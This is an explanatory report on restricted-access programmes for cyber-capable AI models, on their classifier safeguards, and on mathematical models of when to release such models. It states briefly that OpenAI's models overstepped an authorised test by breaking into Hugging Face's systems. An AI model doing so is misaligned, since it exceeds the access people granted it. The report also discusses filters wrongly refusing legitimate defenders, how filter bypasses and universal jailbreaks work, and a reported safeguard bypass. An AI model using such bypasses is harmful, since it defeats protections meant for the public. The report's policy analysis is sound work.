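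If the vendor has its own team that attacks its products to test them, that team could seek Red Team Access. It would have to prove that the company runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current certificate or a paid bug bounty at least a year old. It would also have to show evidence of the testers' skill and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. An outside testing firm has to apply in its own name. A small firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

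Anthropic and the US government together review each organisation that applies for Specialized Access. The applicant has to show that it is allowed to test systems of that kind and list the work it cannot do with Red Team Access. An applicant that qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while Anthropic considers the rest of the application.

Anyone who stole an approved user's login would get the same model with the same reduced filters. Amazon has already found criminals stealing keys to AI services. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, users with Defense Access must stop using long-lived keys and use logins that resist phishing. The two higher tiers also require background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic.

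Approval changes the filters, but all three tiers still prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic), physical damage and mass destruction of data. By default, Anthropic also records what approved users do so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt from this record-keeping when they use the models for internal work. They may have good reasons, such as client confidentiality, but Anthropic would find it harder to investigate misuse of their accounts.

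By default, approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems. A company that wants to use the model for its customers needs separate approval for each service. In the simplest arrangement, the company's staff run the model and the customer sees only finished work, such as a list of flaws or a repaired program. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers give the model their own instructions.

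Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, such as serving customers without approval. An organisation that exceeds its number of approved users automatically loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Withdrawal stops further use of the model but cannot take back an exploit that a user has already built, so the checks before approval matter more than the power to withdraw access.

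An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons unrelated to skill for refusing an organisation. These include having a main business outside cyber defence, being subject to laws that could compel it to share access, and serving mostly military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme two months before Glasswing. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under its own framework, according to Fortune (2026). The same day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in which people who verified their identity would have fewer security requests blocked. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to defensive work.

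On 14 April, a week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI said it would expand the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that a company should not try "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective tests, such as proof of identity, which it could apply to large and small defenders alike and eventually automate. This approach can grow much faster than a list of chosen partners. But a person who passes an identity check can still misuse the model, so the developer relies more on monitoring and on the user's fear of losing access or being traced.

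OpenAI restricted its most permissive models. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, only to users in the highest tiers, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that customers who wanted no record of their use might face limits, especially if they reached the model through another company's platform, where OpenAI could see less about who was using it and why.

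By May OpenAI offered three levels of access under a new name, Daybreak. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* describes them as GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests. Verified defenders still could not use the middle level to steal credentials or attack other people's systems, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. From 1 June approved users also had to use phishing-resistant logins.

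On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which it recommends for most defenders, provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen ordinary customers' security requests. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security work, at that time GPT-5.6-Cyber. Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI checks identity and account security, restricts what approved users may do, monitors them and requires legal assurances. Since 1 September individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in.

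The difference between the tiers is large because Daybreak Blue removes only the separate filter that blocks requests, and the model can still refuse them because of its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, including some to develop exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent, up from 57.3 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had frustrated researchers.

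These figures cover only advanced requests, so Daybreak Blue may still be useful for everyday defence. GPT-5.6-Cyber even did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of how well models find and report flaws, partly because its reports were sometimes too short. But a model that completes 95 per cent of advanced requests does little to prevent misuse by someone who shouldn't have it, so nearly all the protection comes from checking users, securing their accounts and watching what they do.

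OpenAI has been more willing than Anthropic to let defenders reach its models through other companies' products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the firms that may build the models into security products and services. OpenAI reviews each prospective partner, and its engineers help build and test the product and its safeguards. A small company with no security team may benefit more from such a product than from direct access to a model it doesn't know how to use. However, the developer knows less about the final user, which is why Anthropic has kept its rules narrower.

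GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November, is under tighter control than its predecessor. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. These customers were selected from Daybreak Red, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the other Red customers are to get access later. Customers already approved for Daybreak Red therefore need a second approval to use this model. OpenAI charges $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice the launch price of Mythos 5.

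OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that a researcher sets. Checking who uses a model does not stop the model from going beyond an authorised test on its own, as OpenAI's models did in July when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The two companies' programmes look more alike now than in April. Anthropic began with chosen partners and now accepts individuals who show a passport. OpenAI now selects the first users of its strongest security model, although it had objected to choosing defenders centrally.

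### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, 63 days after Glasswing's launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with cybersecurity safeguards in place. Glasswing's partners got the restricted Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with those safeguards lifted.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. Other safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and searching past use for patterns of misuse.

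With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of exploitation and hacking, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. When the classifiers work, an attacker gets no more help with an exploit than Opus 4.8 provides. Even with its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 built far fewer working exploits than Mythos Preview in the earlier tests by Xiao and colleagues.

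The public release therefore did not end the defenders' head start, because Anthropic kept the full cyber capability restricted. Had Anthropic released that too, defenders would have had only 63 days to prepare, while owners in Moody's data took a median of 87 days to patch exploited flaws. Attackers did gain a better model for ordinary programming, some of which is useful to criminals, but Anthropic could not have withheld that without withholding the product.

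### Why the filters stop harmless requests

A classifier has to sort requests that range from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, with many in between. Anthropic deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless, a band it calls the "safety margin", so that a dangerous request that looks slightly safer than it is will still be blocked. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

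A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, customers send a million requests, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others stops 990 dangerous requests, misses 10, and stops 19,980 harmless ones. About 95 per cent of the requests it stops are harmless, because attackers are rare. If the developer widens the margin so that the filter catches 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it misses only one dangerous request but stops 49,950 harmless ones, almost 30,000 more than before.

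In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, so the filters hardly affect most customers. But false alarms fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as maintainers looking for flaws in their own code. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. A public release with safeguards works least well for the people early access is meant to help, so a developer that relies on strict filters also needs an approval programme.

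At launch, Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected false alarms to decline (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). But a stricter classifier, in use from 1 July, flagged harmless requests more often.

### What filters can and cannot promise

The company tries to make getting past its filters slow and difficult enough that it can detect an attempt and respond before the method causes harm on a large scale. It does not promise that nobody will succeed. The harm a method could cause depends largely on how general it is. Some methods work only for one narrow task, while a "universal jailbreak" would let a user use the model as if it had no safeguards.

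A filter can let the occasional dangerous request through and still stop a long attack, as long as its misses are random. Suppose it misses one dangerous request in a hundred. Somebody who sends 100 such requests has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. But a complete attack needs many answers that build on each other, and the chance that 20 requests in a row would all get through is practically zero. Each blocked request also gives the developer another reason to examine the account. If someone finds a universal method for getting past the filter, however, the misses are no longer random and every step of the attack can succeed.

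Before Fable 5's launch, an outside contest that offered rewards for finding weaknesses in its filters produced no universal method of bypassing them in more than 1,000 hours of testing. AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Both results fit Anthropic's view that it is probably impossible to prevent such methods completely. They suggest that the filters were strong at launch, but are little evidence of how the filters would hold up against well-funded attackers over several months.

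Anthropic keeps a record of all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including use by businesses that previously could ask it to keep none. An attack can be spread over many requests that each look harmless, and the record lets investigators connect them. Anthropic says that it does not train models on this data, logs every time a person looks at it and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers with confidential code or medical records still have to trust another company with them for a month. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy has "real costs for us with customers".

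On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after its own testers at CAISI had reviewed the safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Public access returned the next day.

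Anthropic objected that the method had exposed nothing unique to Fable 5, since weaker public models had found the same flaws in the company's tests. If so, the method gave attackers little they could not already get, and the suspension did little for security while depriving Glasswing's partners of Mythos 5. But officials had reason to worry about a method that got past a safeguard so soon after launch, and they could not immediately know how far it extended. Anthropic and the officials had no agreed way to judge how serious the problem was.

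Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a method on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The method in Amazon's report would probably score low on the first criterion.

Anthropic received the order on a Friday evening and was able to disable both models for every customer, which nobody could do with an open-weight model such as GPT-2. Disabling them cut off defenders as well as attackers, so an organisation that builds its security work around one company's model needs a plan for losing access to it.

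### Commercial motives

Both companies argue that restricted access gives defenders a temporary advantage that they should use. In February OpenAI expected many capable models from different developers, including open-weight models, to become available soon. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If these forecasts are right, either withholding a model from everyone or releasing it to everyone at once would deprive defenders of time they need.

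Restricted access also gives the companies something to sell and influence over who can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, in an industry where most of the advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of Glasswing's launch partners, sell security products. Their early access may have helped millions of customers, but it could also have given both firms an advantage over smaller rivals that had to wait.

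The timing of Fable 5's release is open to a more direct criticism. In April, Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such a model to everyone. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards a general release would require and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Outsiders could see nothing that had changed in that week. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, points out that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch. Fable 5 was also likely to bring in a lot of money, since it cost twice as much as the Opus models.

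Anthropic says the safeguards had improved. It had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, and governments, outside companies and its own staff had tested them for thousands of hours. Work on that scale must have been well under way on 2 June, which makes that day's statement hard to understand. The company may have been describing a stricter standard, or the text may have been out of date when it appeared. The listing is a reason to suspect commercial pressure, but Anthropic also withheld the most dangerous capability, accepted many false alarms and imposed a data policy that some customers disliked. A company interested only in sales would probably have used weaker filters.

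Strong filters can also help a company commercially, because they let it sell most of a model's capabilities without selling the ones that frighten governments. The company then has both security and commercial reasons to build them. But when it decides whether the filters are good enough, it is judging its own work and stands to make a great deal of money if it approves them.

### The pause of November 2026

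On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, and postponed some launches. It did so because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) likewise reports that the company aims to keep safety measures in step with development.

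Some reports, including Johnson's, conflate this pause with a second delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its alignment (how reliably the model acts as people intend). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay. The six-week figure does not apply to the pause on releases, which covers existing models, began before 30 November and lasts until the classifiers improve.

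The pause is consistent with Anthropic's judgement in June. Filters that are good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one, because each dangerous request that gets through can do more harm. If a filter lets through 10 dangerous requests in a million and a new model makes each of them five times as harmful, the filter must let through only 2 to keep the total harm unchanged. Unless its designers find a better way to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, it will have to block more harmless ones. OpenAI was more optimistic in April. It expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for its next, more powerful models, though it also foresaw a need for broader defences in the long run.

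*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that such steps can influence competitors as well as reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models. Amodei argues that responsible practices help a company attract staff and customers, which pushes other companies to adopt them. He considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but wants the industry to slow down. He also proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, so that developers would no longer decide alone whether their safeguards are adequate.

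The essay did not satisfy critics who want a longer halt. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls it a step in the right direction but argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland's main concern is that developers will lose control of far more capable systems, and better filters against hackers would not prevent that.

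Days before Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. The newly listed shares rose by about 7 per cent when Amodei published his essay announcing the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have liked the pause or may have been reacting to something else, and postponed launches may still cost Anthropic sales.

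The pause gives approved software defenders a head start if they can use the withheld models in the meantime. If nobody outside Anthropic can use them, defenders gain only more time to install patches for known flaws.

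## Mathematical models of when to release

A developer that holds a model back has to decide for how long. A longer wait gives defenders more time to patch, but it reduces the developer's sales and achieves little once attackers have a substitute. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this choice. Nobody has measured the inputs well enough to calculate a release date, but the formulas show which quantities matter most.

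### What a deadline does to a vendor

The oldest of these models deal with the disclosure of a single flaw. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep the flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. In the model, the best period of secrecy is long enough for the vendor to finish the patch and short enough to make it hurry.

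Suppose, for example, that a patch on day 30 costs the vendor $250,000 because engineers have to stop all other work. A patch on day 90 costs $80,000 and one on day 180 costs $50,000. Until the patch arrives, customers lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $20,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a tenth of those losses, through lost business, and chooses the date that costs it least.

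| Deadline | When the vendor patches | Customers' losses | Losses plus cost of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 180 | $180,000 | $230,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $90,000 | $170,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 90, with the flaw public for 60 days | $1,230,000 | $1,310,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor patches slowly because customers bear most of the cost of waiting. A 90-day deadline makes a later patch expensive for the vendor too. A 30-day deadline backfires because rushing the patch would cost the vendor $253,000, while missing the deadline would cost it only $203,000.

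Vendors seem to work to the deadline they are given. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on AI and software flaws, examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors with a 120-day deadline. The median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, but it includes only 28 fixes. Google's Chrome team is faster, with medians of 36 to 45 days in 2026 for reports from outsiders, and 16 to 26 days for reports that credit an AI system with finding the flaw.

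*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) added a hacker who decides whether to search for flaws and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if searching takes the hacker little effort. Otherwise, a public notice gives him a flaw he would not have looked for. If searching takes little effort, he will probably find a flaw anyway, so secrecy protects few people and users are better off with the update.

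Searching for flaws takes less effort with AI, so Canann's result supports the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic adopted in November. Landolt and colleagues start from the same result. Even if secrecy about a flaw no longer gives defenders a head start, the developer of an AI model may be able to give them one by controlling who gets the model.

### When both sides get better at finding flaws

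A developer could instead release the model to everyone at once and hope that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. If the two searches are unrelated, the defender will on average have found a share D/N of the attacker's flaws too. The attacker is left with this many zero-days:

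A × (N − D)/N

If a program has 10 flaws and the attacker and defender each find two, the attacker is left with an average of 2 × 8/10, or 1.6, that the defender has missed. This number peaks at 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when both find all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border, where half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one because invaders can go around it.

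The result depends on several assumptions. If both sides use the same AI model, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. The program also gains no new flaws in the mathematical model, although real software does, and each stronger AI model has found flaws that earlier ones missed. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove a related result about attacks on AI systems in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They show that lasting repairs can eventually cover a fixed, finite set of attacks, but if the set keeps growing, some attacks may always remain open even though each one is eventually covered.

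The most problematic assumption in 2026 is that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. If defenders repair only a share s of the flaws they find, the attacker has A × (N − sD)/N usable flaws. With equal effort on both sides, that number peaks when each side has found N/(2s) flaws. If s is below one half, the peak lies beyond the total number of flaws, so more searching by both sides always helps the attacker. Anthropic's dashboard showed that 12 per cent of reported flaws had been patched in early November. At that rate, the attacker could still use 8.8 of the ten flaws after both sides had found them all. The share should rise as maintainers work through recent reports, but the later phase, in which defenders gain, begins only once repair keeps up with discovery.

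The late-patching companies that Murphy and Stone describe may never reach that phase. If a company's own software has ten flaws and the company keeps finding two of them while attackers go from finding two to finding all ten, the attackers' zero-days rise from an average of 1.6 to 8.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled the race between patching and exploitation after a vulnerability is discovered. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30 per cent more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without the technology, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the work. This is because the exploit would be ready at once, but owners would still take as long as before to install the patch. If owners installed patches five times as fast, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities would fall by about a quarter.

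### Queues of unpatched flaws

Repair also slows down when too many flaws are reported at once. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company with a limited repair team and finds that faster discovery alone does not make the company safer. Reports pile up, staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones, and the backlog leaves more systems open to attack.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that defenders must meet to keep up with attackers. In its main model, each active attacker draws others to the same flaw and leaves after exploiting it, so the number of attackers on a flaw grows at a net rate κ. Defenders find each flaw at rate δ and can patch μ flaws per unit of time, while γ new ones appear. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the discovery rate δ and the spare patching capacity μ − γ are each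 greater than κ, so extra capacity in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other.

AI can break this condition even if it boosts attackers and defenders equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attacker attracts another attacker each week and attackers leave at a rate of 0.8 a week, so κ is 0.2. Defenders find flaws at a rate of 0.5 a week. If AI doubles the attraction rate to 2 and the discovery rate to 1, but the departure rate stays the same, κ rises to 1.2 and exceeds the discovery rate.

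The average can be infinite even when most flaws are patched in time, because a few stay open very long and draw very many attackers. Real attackers are finite in number and lose interest, and Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which interest fades. The condition is therefore best read as a warning about old, forgotten flaws. It can also guide how defenders divide a fixed total capacity between discovery and patching. The best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity. A developer that gives defenders a much better search tool but no help with repairs moves them away from that split.

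### The race in *The Oracle's Gambit*

Landolt and colleagues model the release decision itself as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, anticipating how the others will respond. The leader is an AI developer, which announces who will get its new model and when. A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three flaws for 48 weekly rounds.

Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to detect the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch has shipped, the attacker can skip detection and try to build an exploit from the patch. Shipping always succeeds. Every other step toward a patch or an exploit has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model.

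The developer has three options. Public release gives the new model to both sides at once. A defenders-first release gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker some number of weeks later. An embargo leaves both sides with the previous model for all 48 weeks.

If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 0.31 chance of detecting a flaw in a given week and a 0.26 chance of writing an exploit. The attacker therefore needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. A defender with the same model has weekly chances of 0.31 for detecting the flaw, 0.31 for writing the patch and 0.37 for testing it, and needs one more week to ship it. The defender's average is therefore 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2 weeks.

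With Claude Opus 4.6, the older model, the attacker's chances are 0.22 and 0.14, and the defender's are 0.22, 0.24 and 0.29. The last column below, calculated from the same weekly chances, shows how often the patch ships before the exploit is ready when both sides work on a single flaw and the attacker does not get a new model midway.

| Release | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Patch comes first |
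|---|---|---|---|
| Public: Mythos Preview on both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 25% |
| Embargo: Opus 4.6 on both sides | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 38% |
| Defenders first: Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 49% |

In this model, releasing to defenders first puts the defender slightly ahead on average. The time the attacker needs varies so much that the exploit is still ready no later than the patch in about half of all races. Even when the patch ships first, systems remain open to attack until their owners install it.

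Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to having fewer steps to complete. Judging by their numbers, uneven progress in exploiting and patching also seems to matter. If both sides used GPT-4o, the defender would finish in 34.7 weeks on average and the attacker in 39.3. The attacker moves ahead only with Claude Opus 4.5. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch roughly tripled. A future model that improved mainly at patching could therefore put the defender ahead again, even though the defender has more steps.

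### How long the head start should last

The model's unit of harm is one week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched, and the harm shrinks as owners install the patch. The defender's score also drops by 0.05 for each action it takes. With two flaws, public release of Mythos Preview gives the defender a score of −13.22, equivalent to about 13 weeks of attacks on unpatched systems.

If the attacker instead stays one generation behind throughout, the score improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview improves the score much less, from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks become more frequent. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's lead matters more than how good the models are.

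The developer also incurs a penalty for delay, which the paper sets at 0.05 a week. With two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks. It improves the defender's score by 3.48 compared with public release and carries a penalty of 24 × 0.05, or 1.20, for a net gain of 2.28. Extending the head start to all 48 weeks would raise the improvement only to 3.75 while doubling the penalty to 2.40, for a net gain of 1.35.

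With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. Both figures are a little longer than the defender needs to ship its patches, which is about 10 weeks for one flaw and 20 for two in a row. A second flaw nearly doubles the time because the defender in the model works on one thing at a time. Real defenders have many teams working in parallel on thousands of flaws, so the slowest important repair would matter more to them than the number of flaws.

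The nine weeks between Glasswing's launch and Fable 5's public release were shorter than either window, though Anthropic kept the full cyber capability restricted after the release.

### How far to trust the 24 weeks

Landolt and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to estimate the weekly chances of success. It played five security experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and each persona estimated the chances for five AI models from benchmark results. To allow for disagreement among the personas, the researchers drew 150 random sets of chances for each step from one model to the next, assuming a single flaw. A defenders-first release was best in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws, depending on the step. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it was best in 95 per cent. The median window for that step was 12 weeks, and the middle 80 per cent of draws ranged from 9 to 15 weeks.

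This test accounts for disagreement among the personas but not for errors they share, which are likely because they all run on the same model. Some estimates also look wrong against real data. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 0.29 weekly chance of turning a patch into an exploit, which implies an average of more than three weeks. In Anthropic's tests, the same model built its first working Firefox exploit from a patch in under an hour. Weekly rounds are also too long to model attacks that take only hours. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, in which an attacker with hundreds of AI agents needed less than four hours to achieve the first real break-in.

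The panel may also have underestimated how long defenders take. Its figures imply that the time to write, test and ship a patch fell from about 20 weeks with GPT-4o to 7 weeks with Mythos Preview. *SoK* found no such fall in the Zero Day Initiative's records, where the median stayed between 14 and 17 weeks each year. Chrome takes 5 to 6 weeks, close to the Mythos Preview figure, but it is not typical of vendors. If attackers are faster than the panel assumed and ordinary vendors slower, public release would do more harm than the model shows. The defenders-first release would also protect fewer people, because patches would arrive later and exploits sooner.

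The model also overestimates how quickly owners install patches. Landolt and colleagues took an average repair time of about 63 days (nine weeks) from Edgescan's data but used it as the time for everyone to install the patch, with coverage rising steadily after it ships. The average owner would then install it after only about four and a half weeks. For the average to be 63 days, full coverage should take about 18 weeks. A slower rollout would increase the damage under every policy, though its effect on the best window is unclear.

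The researchers had no public data from which to estimate the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked 0.05, a value at which the choice of window was not trivial. Higher values shorten the best window in steps. In the Mythos Preview case, some head start remained best across the range they report, so the argument for a head start depends less on the assumed cost than the figure of 24 weeks does.

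A more serious omission is that the model has only one developer, so the attacker cannot get a better AI model elsewhere. In practice, competitors release AI models often. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of how quickly AI models lose their value, models two competing developers. When a release costs each of them less than 1 per cent of annual revenue, the simulated lead changes eight to twelve times a year, or about four or five times in 24 weeks. In the paper's sample of 30 frontier releases, Anthropic's median release came one week after a rival's.

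A rival's new model may take the overall lead but still be worse at attacking software, so it does not always give attackers a substitute. But if a substitute arrives in week 8 of a 24-week window, the remaining 16 weeks protect defenders much less and cost the developer just as much as before. Landolt and colleagues list competition between labs as an extension for later work.

### Who finds a substitute first

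*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) bases its mathematical model on the substitutes for authorised access to an AI model. A state agency that cannot get a restricted model may steal it, copy its abilities through an intermediary's account or use a comparable foreign one. A small hospital or a volunteer maintainer usually has none of these options. Withholding a model could therefore delay defenders longer than it delays the most capable attackers.

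Commey gives each group a rate at which its members obtain a substitute, and restriction favours the group with the higher rate. The baseline rates, which are illustrative rather than measured, are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers (an average wait of about 12.6 months) and 0.70 a year for defenders without access (about 17 months). After t years, the chance that a member of a group with rate λ still has no substitute is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. After one year, 61 per cent of the sophisticated attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute.

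The same calculation shows who gains from a release. If every group could use the model equally well, release would matter only to people who still had no substitute a year later. That is 39 per cent of sophisticated attackers and 50 per cent of defenders, so defenders would gain more than sophisticated attackers. Amateur attackers would gain the most, because nearly all of them would still have no other way to get such a capability.

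The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. With a rate of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, release gives attackers about 3.7 times as much new capability as it gives defenders. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Each release decision therefore requires measuring which group finds substitutes faster, rather than assuming that hackers always find a way round restrictions.

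### The chance that a head start works

A defenders-first programme succeeds for a given system only if selected defenders deploy protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the developer releases it to everyone. Commey's formula for the chance of this uses the rate μ at which those defenders deploy protection, the rate λ at which attackers find a substitute, and the time τ, in years, until public release.

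At any time t, the rate at which defenders are just finishing is μe^(−μt). The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from 0 to τ gives the chance of success:

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the developer never released the model. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

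With Commey's λ of 0.95 and an illustrative μ of 2, which means deployment takes six months on average, the first factor is 2/2.95, or 68 per cent. A window of 63 days (0.173 years) makes the second factor 40 per cent and the chance of success about 27 per cent. A window of 168 days, the 24 weeks in *The Oracle's Gambit*, raises the chance to about 50 per cent, and an unlimited window would raise it only to 68 per cent.

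| Average time to deploy protection | Attackers' average time to find a substitute | 63-day window | 168-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.6 months | 27% | 50% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's baseline) | 12.6 months | 33% | 58% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 21% | 31% |
| 6.5 weeks | 12.6 months | 70% | 88% |

In a short window, slow deployment does more harm than substitutes do. If attackers could never find a substitute, as in *The Oracle's Gambit*, the 63-day chance in the first row would rise only from 27 to 29 per cent. Cutting the average deployment time from six months to six and a half weeks would raise it to 70 per cent. Substitutes matter more in a longer window, where they reduce the chance from 60 to 50 per cent.

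A μ of 2 is somewhat pessimistic for patching alone. Moody's found that half of exploited flaws were patched within 87 days, which corresponds to a μ of about 2.9. But defenders also have to find the flaw and write the patch before owners can install it. The formula treats deployment as a single event with the same chance of completion every day, but a vendor's testing takes some minimum time, so the estimate is too high for a short window. The formula also leaves out patches that do not work and selected defenders who leak the model.

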